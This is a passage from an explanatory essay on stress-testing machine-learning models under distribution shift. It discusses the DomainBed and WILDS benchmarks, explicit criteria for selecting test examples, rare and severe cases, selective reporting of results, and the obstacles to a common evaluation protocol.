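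Under the same conditions, none of the 14 methods beat carefully tuned ordinary training by more than about one point on average. The best averaged 67.5%, against 66.6% for ordinary training. The rule for selecting a model made more difference than the method. Ordinary training averaged 63.2% when researchers selected the model by leaving out a further domain, 66.6% when they used held-out data from the training domains, and 68.7% when they used data from the test domain itself. Using test-domain data for selection could therefore add 2.1 points to a paper's results, more than twice the advantage of the best method. For this reason, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz consider a method incomplete if it doesn't specify how to select a model.

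Comparing methods this fairly takes a lot of computation. The seven datasets have 31 domains to leave out, so evaluating one method takes 31 × 20 × 3 = 1,860 training runs, not counting the extra runs for the selection rule that leaves out a further domain.

Neither benchmark sets a passing score. Both rank methods, and the top-ranked method may still not be good enough for any hospital. Platte and colleagues cite WILDS as evidence that ordinary test scores systematically overstate performance under natural shifts. But Koh and colleagues selected datasets with large performance drops, so WILDS can't show how often shifts cause harm.

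### Choosing tests by explicit criteria

A shared protocol could standardise how testers select examples without prescribing the examples themselves. *Towards Systematic Evaluation in Machine Learning through Automated Stress Test Creation*, a 2021 workshop paper, proposes a framework that describes stress tests by their criteria for including or excluding examples. The framework was a response to the many alternative benchmarks, each with its own way of generating or selecting data. The paper also presents NOOCh, a set of stress tests that software can assemble in large numbers from naturally occurring examples.

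Suppose a model has to recognise boats, and most boats in its training photographs are on water. A tester could select boat photographs with no water label, or ones whose overall scene looks unlike the usual boat scenes. A photograph of a boat on a trailer in a harbour car park might meet only the first criterion, if the harbour still looks like a typical boat scene. Both tests check for reliance on the background, but they contain different photographs and may rank two models differently. The NOOCh experiments showed that such choices can change the conclusions.

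Written criteria would let a second tester build an equivalent test from other data and let readers see what the first tester left out. Hospitals could apply the same criterion, such as "patients with no treatment order before the score", to their own records without exchanging them. But the criteria depend on labels, so a tester can select photographs of boats without water only if someone has recorded whether each photograph contains water. Stating a criterion also doesn't show that it is the right one.

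### Rare and severe cases

Rostamzadeh and colleagues also criticize average scores on shifted data, because rare cases still have little effect on them. They compare such cases to Meltdown, a security flaw in processors that ordinary use would hardly ever reveal but that had serious consequences. Software engineers write tests for such cases instead of waiting for them to turn up in a random sample. They first test small parts of the program, then how the parts work together.

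Suppose a child runs in front of a car in one of every 10,000 driving scenes. A random sample would need about 3 million scenes to include 300 such cases, but an engineer could stage or simulate 300 directly. Even if a system handled all 300 correctly, the 3/n rule wouldn't apply, because the scenes weren't randomly sampled from real driving. Handwritten cases help find failures but are poor for estimating how often they occur, so a protocol needs random samples too.

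Rostamzadeh and colleagues also want testers to rank failures by severity and to test a model together with the software around it, where small errors can compound. They recommend involving people who know the social setting, because developers may not think of every way a failure could hurt someone. This takes staff time, and even a moderately large software project can need hundreds of person-hours to write its test cases.

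### The case for a common protocol

A common protocol would let buyers compare products. It would also help researchers, since results from WILDS and DomainBed suggest that many apparent improvements disappear once everyone follows the same procedure.

Shared tests also make it harder to report only favourable results. If a model's accuracy averaged 70% over 20 shifts, with a standard deviation of 5 points between shifts, a company that published only the best five results could report an average of about 76%. Each figure would be true, but readers couldn't tell that 15 results were missing unless the protocol had named all 20 shifts in advance.

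A standard would also help with accountability, which Platte and colleagues, borrowing from political science, define as having to explain one's conduct to others who can question and judge it. A regulator can judge a developer's conduct more easily if it knows which tests the developer ought to have run. In 2021, Rostamzadeh and colleagues found no standard way even to report which tests a model had passed or failed. Most "model cards", the short documents that developers publish about their models, gave mainly scores on held-out data. A common reporting format would be a modest start and wouldn't require agreement on a passing mark.

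### Obstacles

The uses of machine learning have little in common. A new phone is an important shift in the mine but irrelevant to a sepsis model. Such differences are one reason D'Amour and colleagues prefer tailored tests to fixed benchmarks. A protocol for a single kind of system, such as chest X-ray classifiers, would avoid much of this difficulty, but somebody would have to write and maintain a separate protocol for each kind.

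Developers can also tune their models to a known test without making them more robust elsewhere, as with Taori and colleagues' model trained on altered colours. Keeping some of the test secret helps, and Kelly and colleagues do this with most of *Humanity's First Exam*. A secret test is harder to use in law, though, because a company that fails would want to inspect the questions and challenge mistakes. Replacing the questions regularly would help with both problems, but would make scores from different years harder to compare.

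Standards bodies probably favour general language out of legal caution. If a harmonised European standard set a low passing mark, a weak system could pass and its maker would be presumed to comply with the law. A high mark could keep a useful system off the market. Asking each developer to justify a threshold avoids both mistakes but makes results harder to compare. A record of a failed stress test could also become evidence against a company in court, which gives companies an incentive to run fewer optional tests. A compulsory list of tests would remove that incentive.

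A common test needs data that everyone can use, but the most relevant data are often private. A protocol could send the software to the data and collect only the scores, much as Wong and colleagues did with four health systems. Each hospital would still have to label its own cases, and the scores would be comparable only if all the hospitals defined sepsis the same way.
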